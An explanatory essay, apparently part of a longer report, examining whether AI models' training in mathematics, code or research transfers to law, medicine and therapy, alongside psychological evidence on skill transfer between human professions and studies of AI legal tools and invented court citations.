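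Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from other subjects.

| Test (% correct) | Before | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
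| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Medical examinations (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training models on mathematics helped with code but not with law. The medical results were mixed, and finance scores fell regardless of the type of training.

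This is the most direct evidence against transfer to professional fields, but it is weaker than it looks, mainly because of the last column. Training on 40,000 questions on subjects other than mathematics and code didn't improve the law score either, so the cause may be the model or the training rather than the difference between mathematics and law. The model is small, and before this training it answered only about a quarter of the medical examination questions correctly, which isn't much better than guessing. Individual results also vary erratically. For example, code training lowered the score on HumanEval, another test of short programs, from 65.2% to 53.0%.

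### Better answers or better formatting

Huan and colleagues may have found gains almost everywhere, while Hu and colleagues didn't, because the two studies started with different kinds of models. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow basic instructions, while Huan and colleagues started with a raw model. A raw model may produce the right answer but fail to put it where the scoring program checks, and training on mathematics will teach it where to put answers.

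Lyu (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, New Box*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually teaches a model to write its final answer inside a typeset box. In one example, a model asked about a runner's average speed ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before the training and with a boxed B afterwards. Both answers are right, but a scoring program that reads only boxes marks the unboxed one wrong.

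Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after training, on three general multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which has questions on law and medicine. Lyu scored the same answers in two ways. With scoring programs from public code, the average gain after training was 22.5 points. With a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the response, the gain was 4 points, so over four fifths of the apparent transfer was due to formatting.

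That figure doesn't apply to every study. Lyu found almost no formatting gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu also didn't rescore the results of Huan and colleagues. But when a study reports that mathematics training improved a raw model's score in medicine, some of the gain may come from formatting, depending on how the scoring program found the answers.

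The choice of model matters even when the training data is identical. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that was already an assistant, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields, one improved and the other got worse.

### Approaches carry over more easily than knowledge

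Ziheng Cheng, the lead author of that experiment, and his co-authors try to explain the erratic transfer by dividing problem-solving into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. On 240 questions, they found that the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question after training, down from 3.24 before. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question.

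In their mathematical model, training favours strategies that worked on the practice problems, and the preference spreads to new problems that resemble them. In the idealized limit, the chance of choosing a suitable strategy for a new problem is

chance after training = P(favoured and suitable) ÷ P(favoured),

where both probabilities on the right are those of the untrained model.

Training a model on mathematics could help it with one legal task and ruin its work on another. Suppose a client sends a furious email about a contract. Before training, the model has a 30% chance of looking for one decisive rule, a 20% chance of working through every clause, and a 50% chance of asking what the client wants. Training on mathematics rewards the first two approaches equally and never rewards asking, so the chances become 60%, 40% and zero. The model is now twice as likely to take the right approach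 if the answer is in the small print, but it has no chance of finding out if the client mainly wants an apology. This is an extreme case, and real training stops well short of it.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on different experiments, in which models trained on artificial puzzles and then attempted mathematics. A preference for looking at the structure of a problem carried over, but "domain-specific execution still needs in-domain training".

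The clearest sign of a useful general habit comes from a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, but on tasks that changed existing software, it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. After training, the model did better on all six outside programming benchmarks they tried. On a set of 20 very long projects, it completed five instead of one.

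Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task and concluded that the model had become better at finishing tasks but hadn't gained much knowledge. It implemented every requirement, tested its work against the request instead of its own code, and kept track of what it mustn't break. They also cite earlier work from their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%. All of them work at Surge AI and were testing the company's own training tasks, so they had an interest in the result.

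This is the best support so far for Lifland's argument that agency skills transfer. A lawyer who forgets one of a client's instructions makes much the same mistake as a programmer who forgets a requirement. But the transfer in both directions was between kinds of computer work.

Some experiments train models in skills that might help them learn a profession. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics problems and then also made better use of comments on their code. Trainee therapists need the same skill to learn from their supervisors. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller effect. A model that learned to look things up and study them while doing mathematics gained 1.7 points on a test of searching for information. It also gained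 2.3 points on a test of learning from supplied material, but still scored only 17.1% on that test.

Another skill is predicting how an environment will respond, which a company would need to build simulated clients. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict what a computer's command line would display after each command. Its predictions also improved by 11.5 points for software projects, 11.8 for web searches and 5 for calls to other programs. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that the model already knew most of what it needed. These improvements may not extend to simulated clients, because none of these environments includes people, who don't always say what they mean.

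### Conversation and law as test fields

Conversation is closer to therapy than programming is. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled comparison of training on conversation and training on mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems and rewarded for correct answers. Another was trained on open-ended requests, with its replies scored by a separate model trained on people's preferences.

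| Test | Before | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training produced about 71% of the improvement that conversation training did on Arena-Hard, and 45% on AlpacaEval 2. That is a lot of transfer, though some of it is probably a raw model learning to act as an assistant. More mathematics-style training didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

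The conversation scores come from another AI model judging a single reply to each request, so they don't measure whether the replies helped anyone.

In the other direction, the copy that practised conversation became as good at mathematics as the one that practised mathematics, except on the hardest competition problems. *LegalOne* (2026) similarly reports that a family of Chinese legal models improved at general reasoning although their reinforcement learning used only legal data. The paper attributes this to the rigorous logic that both law and mathematics need.

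The earlier experiment with six fields suggests that raw models may already contain a lot of mathematics that almost any training brings out. If so, an improvement in mathematics after legal training doesn't mean that studying law teaches mathematics, and it gives no reason to expect mathematical training to teach law. The benefit to a new field would depend on how much of that field the model had already learned in pretraining. Models have read an enormous amount about law, so research training might well bring out better legal analysis. They have seen few records of lawyers handling difficult clients, so they have little of that skill for research training to bring out.

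This is also why a gain on law questions isn't a gain in legal practice. A typical benchmark question gives the facts in a paragraph and asks, for example, whether a statement counts as hearsay. Someone has already picked out the facts that matter, and all of them are true. In the fraud case from the beginning, nobody has told the lawyer that one of the dates is false, or that it matters. She has to notice the false date, persuade her client to admit it, and decide what to do before a hearing next week. A model could improve from 58% to 95% on the benchmark without getting better at any of this. Conversely, a habit of checking every detail might help a model catch the false date but barely affect its benchmark score.

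### Why scores rise together

Another argument for transfer is that models good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor, a single dimension of performance common to the tests. Psychologists find a similar factor in people's test results.

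The general factor doesn't show that making a model better at code will make it better at law. Larger models tended to score higher on the factor, and developers usually give a larger model more training in everything, so scores in both fields could rise together even if training in one didn't help the other. Suppose code and law have nothing in common, and a model's score in each is 20 points plus 20 for every unit of training in that field.

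| Model | Units of code training | Units of legal training | Code score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Large | 3 | 3 | 80 | 80 |
| Medium, with extra code | 3 | 2 | 80 | 60 |

Across the first three models, code and law scores correlate perfectly, so a model's code score predicts its law score exactly. The prediction fails for the fourth model because its developer gave it more training in code but not in law. In this example, training in one field does not improve performance in the other, and the scores correlate only because developers increased both kinds of training together.

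Real models probably lie somewhere in between, since Yin and colleagues found genuine improvement across fields. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, as long as companies keep training their models on everything. But it is a poor guide to the superhuman AI researcher, because a company that concentrated on research would be building the fourth model.

### Unfamiliar games and persistent gaps

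Tests of learning avoid part of this problem by giving models tasks they can't have seen. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation puts a system into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, which it has to work out by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a system scores better if it needs few moves compared with them.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, at about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Using the same harness allows scores to be compared directly. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Both runs used the same parameters, so the extra 37 points came from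 the system keeping better track of what it had learned.

Astra learned unknown rules while playing, so the early 2026 claim that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games no longer holds. The result also goes some way towards meeting Erdil's test, in which a system trained on some kinds of game learns a different kind in about an hour. But the test specifies the training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar puzzles Astra had practised on. Although the foundation keeps its scoring games private, a developer could make thousands of others in the same style. If OpenAI did this, Astra has shown only that it can learn a new game of a familiar kind, whereas Erdil asked for a new kind of game. The turn-based puzzles are also very different from a first-person shooter, where the player has to react at once.

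Gaps in ability haven't disappeared either, as Astra's decline on the independent version of GDPval showed. Programming agents have gaps too. They can already operate most of the software offices use, but *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested them on simulated business processes and concluded in April that they "still do not generalize to complex business workflows". Newer models may do better, but being very good at programming hadn't been enough for agents to run these processes by then.

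ARC-AGI-3 suggests how such gaps close. The score rose from near zero in March to above 60% by September, after the test had become one that every leading company wanted to win. That is encouraging for anyone who expects AI to master more fields quickly, but it fits Paleka's view that companies improve whatever they turn to at least as well as it fits transfer. The gaps may also stay visible because jobs change. Narayanan points out that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that when AI takes over some of them, people shift to the ones it still can't do (Cotra and Narayanan).

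### An experiment that would isolate transfer

To find out whether research skill helps with law or therapy, experimenters would need a model whose entire training they knew, saved before it had any special practice in either profession. They would make three copies and train the first on AI research until it was very good. They would train the second, with the same amount of computing, on simple tasks that teach it to follow instructions and format its answers, so that they didn't mistake gains from those skills for transfer from research. The third would train directly on the profession. If even that copy didn't improve, the test would be too insensitive or the model too weak to show anything.

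All three copies would then meet clients played by actors, and experienced lawyers or therapists would grade the meetings without knowing which copy they were watching. The experimenters would repeat the procedure with larger models, since an effect absent at 1.5 billion parameters might appear at a trillion.

Researchers should also measure how fast each copy learns. Suppose the research copy and the formatting copy are equally bad with their first client, but with supervised practice the research copy reaches an acceptable standard after 100 sessions and the formatting copy after 1,000. A test on the first day would find no transfer, even though research training had cut the practice required by 90%. Almost none of the experiments above measure learning speed, which matters most to the disagreement between people who expect fast learners and people who expect years of practice.

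Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading models because they don't have the parameters and don't know what the models trained on. Cotra gave the second reason when she told Narayanan that good tests of transfer hardly exist, since no one can tell whether a task is new to a system without knowing what was in its training. Open-weight models solve only the first problem. Mehta and colleagues could train a trillion-parameter model on 64 processors, so the final stage of training isn't prohibitively expensive, but they couldn't remove whatever legal or medical practice the model's developer had already given it. Researchers can build small models from data they fully control, but those may be too weak to learn a profession at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could run the experiment, because they have the early versions of their models and the records of their training.

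## Do human skills carry over from one profession to another?

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether skills carry over by testing people on one skill, training them in another, and then testing the first skill again. They can't undo a person's education to study its effects, just as outsiders can't undo a leading model's training.

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people guess the areas of rectangles and check the right answer after each guess. With practice, the guesses became much more accurate. Most people improved less at judging other shapes, and some didn't improve at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only where the two have elements in common. On this theory, a lawyer who retrains as a therapist keeps the skills the two jobs share, such as taking a careful history, and has to learn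 the rest.

Thorndike and Woodworth noted that they had measured how well people did the second task, not how quickly they could learn it. Someone who had practiced with rectangles might start out no better at triangles but improve faster. Most experiments on AI models also don't measure how quickly the model learns the second task.

### Chess, music and memory exercises

Schools and companies have often hoped that a demanding hobby would improve people's thinking in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many experiments, with nearly 22,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people who learned chess or music, played video games or practised memory exercises got better at things they hadn't practised, such as reasoning and language.

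The effects in the table are fractions of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. On an IQ scale, an effect of 0.12 would be just under 2 points. An active control group spends the same time on another demanding activity, which helps separate the effect of the training from the effect of expecting to improve.

| Training and what the experimenters tested | All control groups | Active control groups only |
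|---|---|---|
| Chess, other abilities | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Music, other abilities | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Memory exercises, other abilities | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| All programmes, other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Memory exercises, different memory tests | 0.30 | 0.24 |

When Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the average effect on other abilities fell from 0.04 to zero. The effect of memory exercises on different memory tests was still 0.19. People get better at tasks similar to the ones they practise, but hardly improve at others.

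The finding of zero effect is less certain than it looks, partly because only three of the chess experiments had an active control group. Other researchers have found little difference between active and passive control groups in general, and critics who reanalysed data on music training still found a small benefit. But even the higher estimates are far too small for chess training to give someone a lawyer's skills.

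These experiments also lasted only weeks or months and mostly tested general mental abilities. None followed scientists who moved into law after ten years of research. Sala and colleagues cite work on schooling, which lasts much longer and seems to raise general ability modestly but fairly consistently. So long and varied training may help more than a term of chess lessons, but nobody has shown that it can replace training in a second profession.

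### Clever people in many jobs

People who expect skills to carry over can point to employers' cognitive tests, since workers with higher scores tend to do better in a very wide range of jobs. In one of the best-known results in the psychology of work, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998 put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

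The estimated correlation was probably too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain an error they had identified the year before. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its staff all score about the same, and the test seems to predict very little. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom companies had usually chosen on other grounds. Their scores varied nearly as much as those of applicants, so the correlations needed little adjustment, but researchers had made a large one anyway.

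Without that adjustment, the estimate drops to 0.31. Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little, but *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found only 0.22 in data from this century.

Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on a cognitive test is in about the top 2%. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the best guess for that person's rank at work depends heavily on which correlation is right:

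| Correlation | Expected rank in job performance |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 85th percentile |
| 0.31 | 73rd percentile |
| 0.22 | 67th percentile |

General ability is still useful in almost every job. But in the revised figures, tests of general ability predict performance less well than tests of knowledge about the particular job (0.40) or structured interviews (0.42), in which every candidate answers the same planned questions.

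These findings are compatible with the failure of chess lessons. Sala and colleagues explain that some people excel in several fields because they learn faster, and their skill in one field needn't have contributed to the next. Suppose a gifted physicist retrains as a barrister in half the usual time. If her identical twin, who spent the same years running a bakery, learns law just as fast, the physics contributed nothing. The job studies can't show whether the physicist benefited from her training in physics or would have learned law quickly anyway. The training experiments can separate these explanations, and they mostly support the second.

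### When practice produces good judgement

Some professionals practise for decades without learning to predict what will happen to the people they deal with. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why, and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds.

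1. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next.
2. The expert must have had the chance to learn these signs, through long practice with quick and unmistakable feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. A stock picker doesn't meet the first condition, because any reliable public sign that a stock will rise would already have changed its price.

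Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people.

*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement develops only under certain conditions. An early review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, found expertise among physicists, mathematicians and accountants, but poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and court judges. Physicians appeared in both groups. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal, since most professionals are expert at some parts of their job and not at others.

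They considered medicine fairly regular, but they didn't assess AI research or trial work. The table applies their two conditions to all four fields.

| Field | How regular it is | How soon and how clearly people learn the result | Where practice should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Fairly regular, since a repeated experiment usually gives a similar result | Hours or weeks for an experiment, but perhaps years for a research direction | Running and fixing experiments |
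| Litigation | Stable rules, but changeable opponents and jurors | One verdict, often months later, with no explanation from the jury | Drafting and procedure |
| Diagnosis | Fairly regular | The next day if a test settles it, and possibly never if the patient goes elsewhere | Common illnesses that a test can confirm |
| Therapy | Good signs of how a patient feels now, weak signs of how they will feel next year | At once for a reaction in the room, slowly and unclearly for recovery | Keeping the patient talking |

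AI research does best, at least for running experiments. Kahneman and Klein's second condition is also close to what reinforcement learning needs, so it would not be surprising if the right-hand column were easiest for machines too.

### Therapists and their first few years

Therapy offers a good test of these conditions, because the counselling centre of a large American university kept records for 18 years. Patients there filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life before every session. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used the answers to follow 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. It compared each therapist's later patients with the same therapist's earlier ones, which avoids the problem that experienced and inexperienced therapists may differ in other ways.

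The patients improved about as much as patients in clinical trials do. But on average, therapists' results got very slightly worse as they gained experience, whether Goldberg and colleagues measured experience in years or in patients seen. Some therapists did improve. According to the entry *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* in FORRT's replication database, a 2022 study by Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis and found largely no link between experience and results.

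On average, these therapists had started graduate school about five years before their first patient in the records, so the study can't show that training is useless. It suggests that whatever therapists learn about helping patients recover, they mostly learn early.

Experience did help in one way, which was that fewer patients left after only one or two sessions. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions well, since therapists find out quickly and unmistakably when a patient doesn't come back. The lower dropout rate might also hide a little improvement in the other results. Goldberg and colleagues measured recovery only in patients who came at least three times, so if experienced therapists keep difficult patients who would have left a beginner, those patients count in their averages and could lower them.

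The therapists could see their patients' scores throughout and use them as they liked, but scores alone evidently weren't enough. A worse score doesn't show which of the therapist's remarks did harm, or whether the cause was something else, such as the patient losing a job. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* discusses what therapists might need instead, and describes a second agency where supervisors routinely went through patients' results with the therapists.

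If decades of seeing patients add little to a therapist's results, an AI system may not need that much experience to match an ordinary therapist, which weakens the case for slow progress. But experience gained in deployment wouldn't automatically improve the system either. It could see a million patients and learn mainly how to stop them leaving rather than how to make them well.

### Whether a generalist can learn law in three months

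Habryka makes a confident recent case for human versatility in *There are only four skills*. He runs Lightcone, which is behind the web forum LessWrong and whose staff do everything from programming to unblocking toilets. He divides skills into four categories (design, technical, management and physical) and argues that anyone good at one task in a category can become expert at any other task in it within six months. He puts writing a legal defence under design, and expects a very smart web designer to hold their own against a company's lawyers after three months.

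He calls the theory wild and bases it on observing a small group of unusually able people in one organization, but parts of it can be compared with larger studies.

He sees little difference between people with four years in an industry and people with twenty, once he allows for intelligence and conscientiousness, and the evidence supports him. Sackett and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.07 between years of experience and job performance, and Goldberg's therapists fit the same pattern. But both comparisons are mostly between people who have already learned the job, so they don't show how a complete newcomer would do.

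The evidence gives less support to his claim that intelligence and conscientiousness explain most of the variation in how well people perform. Squaring a trait's correlation with performance gives the share of variation it accounts for. With the revised figures, general ability accounts for about 10% and conscientiousness for about 4%, or 14% together if the two are unrelated. Even Schmidt and Hunter's older figures give only 36% for the two together. Some of the rest comes from luck and the quirks of the managers who rate performance, but knowledge of the job could still explain much of it.

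Readers of Habryka's essay also objected to his idea of an expert. An engineer wrote that experts solve problems a newcomer wouldn't know exist. Another reader said his first company lost two years and a few million dollars because nobody knew to ask a certain question about the market. When someone raised research mathematics, Habryka accepted that it was among the hardest cases and that he was partly thinking of a more ordinary professional standard. That standard makes the claim much more plausible, at least for written work that an experienced person checks. In the fraud trial, the designer might write a decent defence and still not notice that the client is lying about a date. The designer couldn't rely much on feeling ready either, since Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

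The theory is also weaker evidence than it seems that AI researchers could soon do everything else. AI research is mainly technical, and Habryka expects people to progress slowly when they move between categories. He says a programmer who writes badly would need at least a year to compete with good designers, and a new manager a year or more. Therapy may not belong in any of his four categories. In a footnote, he suggests that if he has missed a category, it could be a "relational" one covering emotional labour, though he doubts it exists. So even on an optimistic account of human learning, a brilliant researcher would need more than three months to become a trial lawyer.

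### What carries over to machines

The failure of far transfer in people is weak evidence about AI, because developers can change a model's size, training method and memory, whereas a chess teacher can't give a pupil a brain that learns faster. The human results count against the idea that research skills will spread to therapy on their own. But they are little help in judging whether an automated researcher could design a better learner, which would be more like creating a person with high general ability than like giving someone chess lessons.

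The link between ability and job performance in people applies poorly to AI models. We can reasonably guess that a superb AI researcher would learn law quickly, because few slow learners get that far in one career. But a model may have reached that level through more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime, in which case its research skill would show very little about how fast it learns.

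Kahneman and Klein's conditions carry over best, because they mostly concern the task rather than the person doing it. If nothing a patient says or does predicts whether they will relapse, no learner can find a pattern. But when there are weak signs, machines have an advantage. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 found no real difference. The rules were often wrong, but they used weak signs more consistently than people do.

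A rule can even make better judgements than the expert it copies. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The experimenter built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and nearly all the formulas were more accurate than their clinicians because they applied the same method every time. An AI system that learned only from records of ordinary professionals might therefore do somewhat better than them, at least at judgements like this one.

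Machines can also pool their results. Sala and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Half of Goldberg's therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the records, so they could hardly have counted recoveries to find out which of two approaches worked better. Copies of one AI therapist could try each approach with 175 patients and compare the results. The counselling centre's records contain about 360 suitable patients a year, enough for about one such comparison. A company with a hundred clinics of that size could make about a hundred comparisons a year if it had a measure of recovery it trusted.

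Kahneman and Klein write that a statistical rule requires, among other things, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change too fast. Diagnosis often meets these requirements, but litigation often doesn't. Nearly all the rules that beat the experts also covered only part of the experts' work. They predicted which patients would attempt suicide or stay longest in hospital, but a person still had to talk to the patients.

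## Law and medicine: from examinations to clients and patients

The statistical rules that beat the experts used facts that other people had collected, as do candidates in law and medical examinations. How well a model's examination marks indicate its ability in practice therefore depends on how much of a lawyer's or doctor's work starts with facts already collected.

### The work in one dispute

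Suppose the owner of a café stops paying rent because the roof leaks, and her landlord sues her for £20,000. She has photographs of the leak. She also texted the landlord a promise to pay everything by June, which she has forgotten or would rather not mention. Her lawyer has at least seven things to do.

| Task | In this dispute | Does it leave a record that someone can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Getting the owner to mention the text message | Hardly. The notes contain what she said, but not what a better question would have brought out |
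| Fact-finding | Dating the photographs and finding her emails about the roof | Partly. A reader can check the documents in the file but can't see the missing ones |
| Research | Finding out when a tenant may withhold rent | Yes. Another lawyer can look up the cases and read them |
| Drafting | Writing the defence | Yes. Another lawyer can compare it with the law and the file |
| Negotiation | Choosing when to make an offer, and how much | Partly. The settlement is on record, but the least the landlord would have taken isn't |
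| Advocacy | Persuading the judge | Partly. There is a judgment, but no second hearing with a different argument |
| Advice under uncertainty | Telling her whether to settle | Hardly. A lawyer who gives her a 60% chance can lose and still have been right |

The advice depends on everything above it. Suppose the lawyer gives her a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost her £5,000 whatever the result. On average, fighting costs her £13,000 (40% of £20,000, plus the £5,000), so she should turn down an offer to settle by paying £15,000. If the lawyer had known about the text message, he might have put her chances at 30%. Fighting would then cost £19,000 on average, and she should have taken the offer. His advice was sound on the facts he had, so a grader who read only his file would give it full marks.

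### GPT-4 and the bar examination

The best-known examination result by a language model dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had scored around the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam. American law graduates must pass this exam before they can practise. GPT-4's score of 297 was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam, according to Tech Brew (2024).

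GPT-4's percentile ranking was less reliable than its score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that the ranking compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates had failed the previous July, and as a group they score much lower than candidates in general. Compared with a recent July group, GPT-4 was at about the 69th percentile overall and about the 48th on the essays, which are the part of the exam most like a lawyer's written work.

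GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but passing turned out to be a poor guide to how useful it was. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. This may be partly because they were new to the tool.

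### Trials with newer models

The next trial used better tools and got better results. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal research product. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it searches a library of legal sources and has the model answer from the passages it finds.

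The 127 participants were law students at Michigan and Minnesota. Each did six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, arranged at random. The assignments, which working lawyers helped to develop, included writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools substantially improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them, according to LawNext (2025).

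Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors published another randomized trial in April 2026, with about 100 second- and third-year law students (Midwest Frontier AI describes the design). Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI use raised overall performance by nearly 60%, and that recent AI tools produced better work than earlier models. Students who used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles no worse afterwards.

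The three trials used different assignments, so their results should not be treated as a trend, but the benefit went from slight to large within about three years. That is fast progress at research and drafting, the two tasks with the best records. But the trials measured students working with AI, and a student is easier to improve than a specialist in landlord and tenant law. Assignments like these also start from a prepared file. In an assignment based on the café owner's case, the text message would either be in the file, where a model would probably notice it, or not exist.

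### Court filings with invented cases

Models also sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist, with plausible names and dates, which no competent lawyer does. Retrieval, which was meant to prevent these hallucinations, has only reduced them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. Those tools have had more than a year to improve since, so current rates may well be lower.

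The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A copy from May 2026 had 1,398. By October 10 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. The database has grown by about five decisions a day since the end of 2025.

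These numbers can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and got right. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is also mostly limited to cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out anything no judge noticed. The growth could come from wider use of AI, judges becoming more suspicious, or both.

Of the roughly 50 most recent decisions in the May copy, 28 involved people representing themselves, and most of the others involved lawyers. In one of the remaining cases, a court annulled a Québec arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In three of the lawyers' cases, the database lists a specialist legal product as the source. In 15 of the entries, at least one cited case was real but didn't support what the filing claimed.

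Misrepresented cases will probably remain a problem for longer than the other kinds of error. A program can look up whether a case exists, and Charlotin has built one that checks references, so AI companies can train against invented citations or filter them out. To catch a misrepresented case, someone has to read it and understand the argument it is supposed to support. But a lawyer who signs a filing is meant to do that, so each error in a lawyer's filing is also a failure by a person who had the knowledge and the duty to check.

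### The work in one consultation

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into a chatbot. The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, and may have ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A full consultation would go roughly like this.

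| Task | With this patient | Does it leave a record that someone can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Finding out what is wrong without settling for "food poisoning" | Hardly. The notes contain the complaint as the patient put it |
| History | Asking about regular medicines, which brings up the insulin | Partly. A transcript contains the questions, and a later diagnosis may reveal a missing one |
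| Examination | Noticing the strange breathing | Partly. Someone else would have to examine the patient or watch a recording |
| Diagnosis | Suspecting ketoacidosis | Yes. Blood tests can settle it the same day |
| Plan | Sending the patient to hospital at once | Partly. Other doctors can judge the plan, but nobody sees what the alternative would have done |
| Explanation | Persuading a tired patient to go, instead of sleeping it off | Yes. The patient arrives or doesn't |
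| Follow-up | Finding out whether the treatment worked | Yes, if anyone asks |

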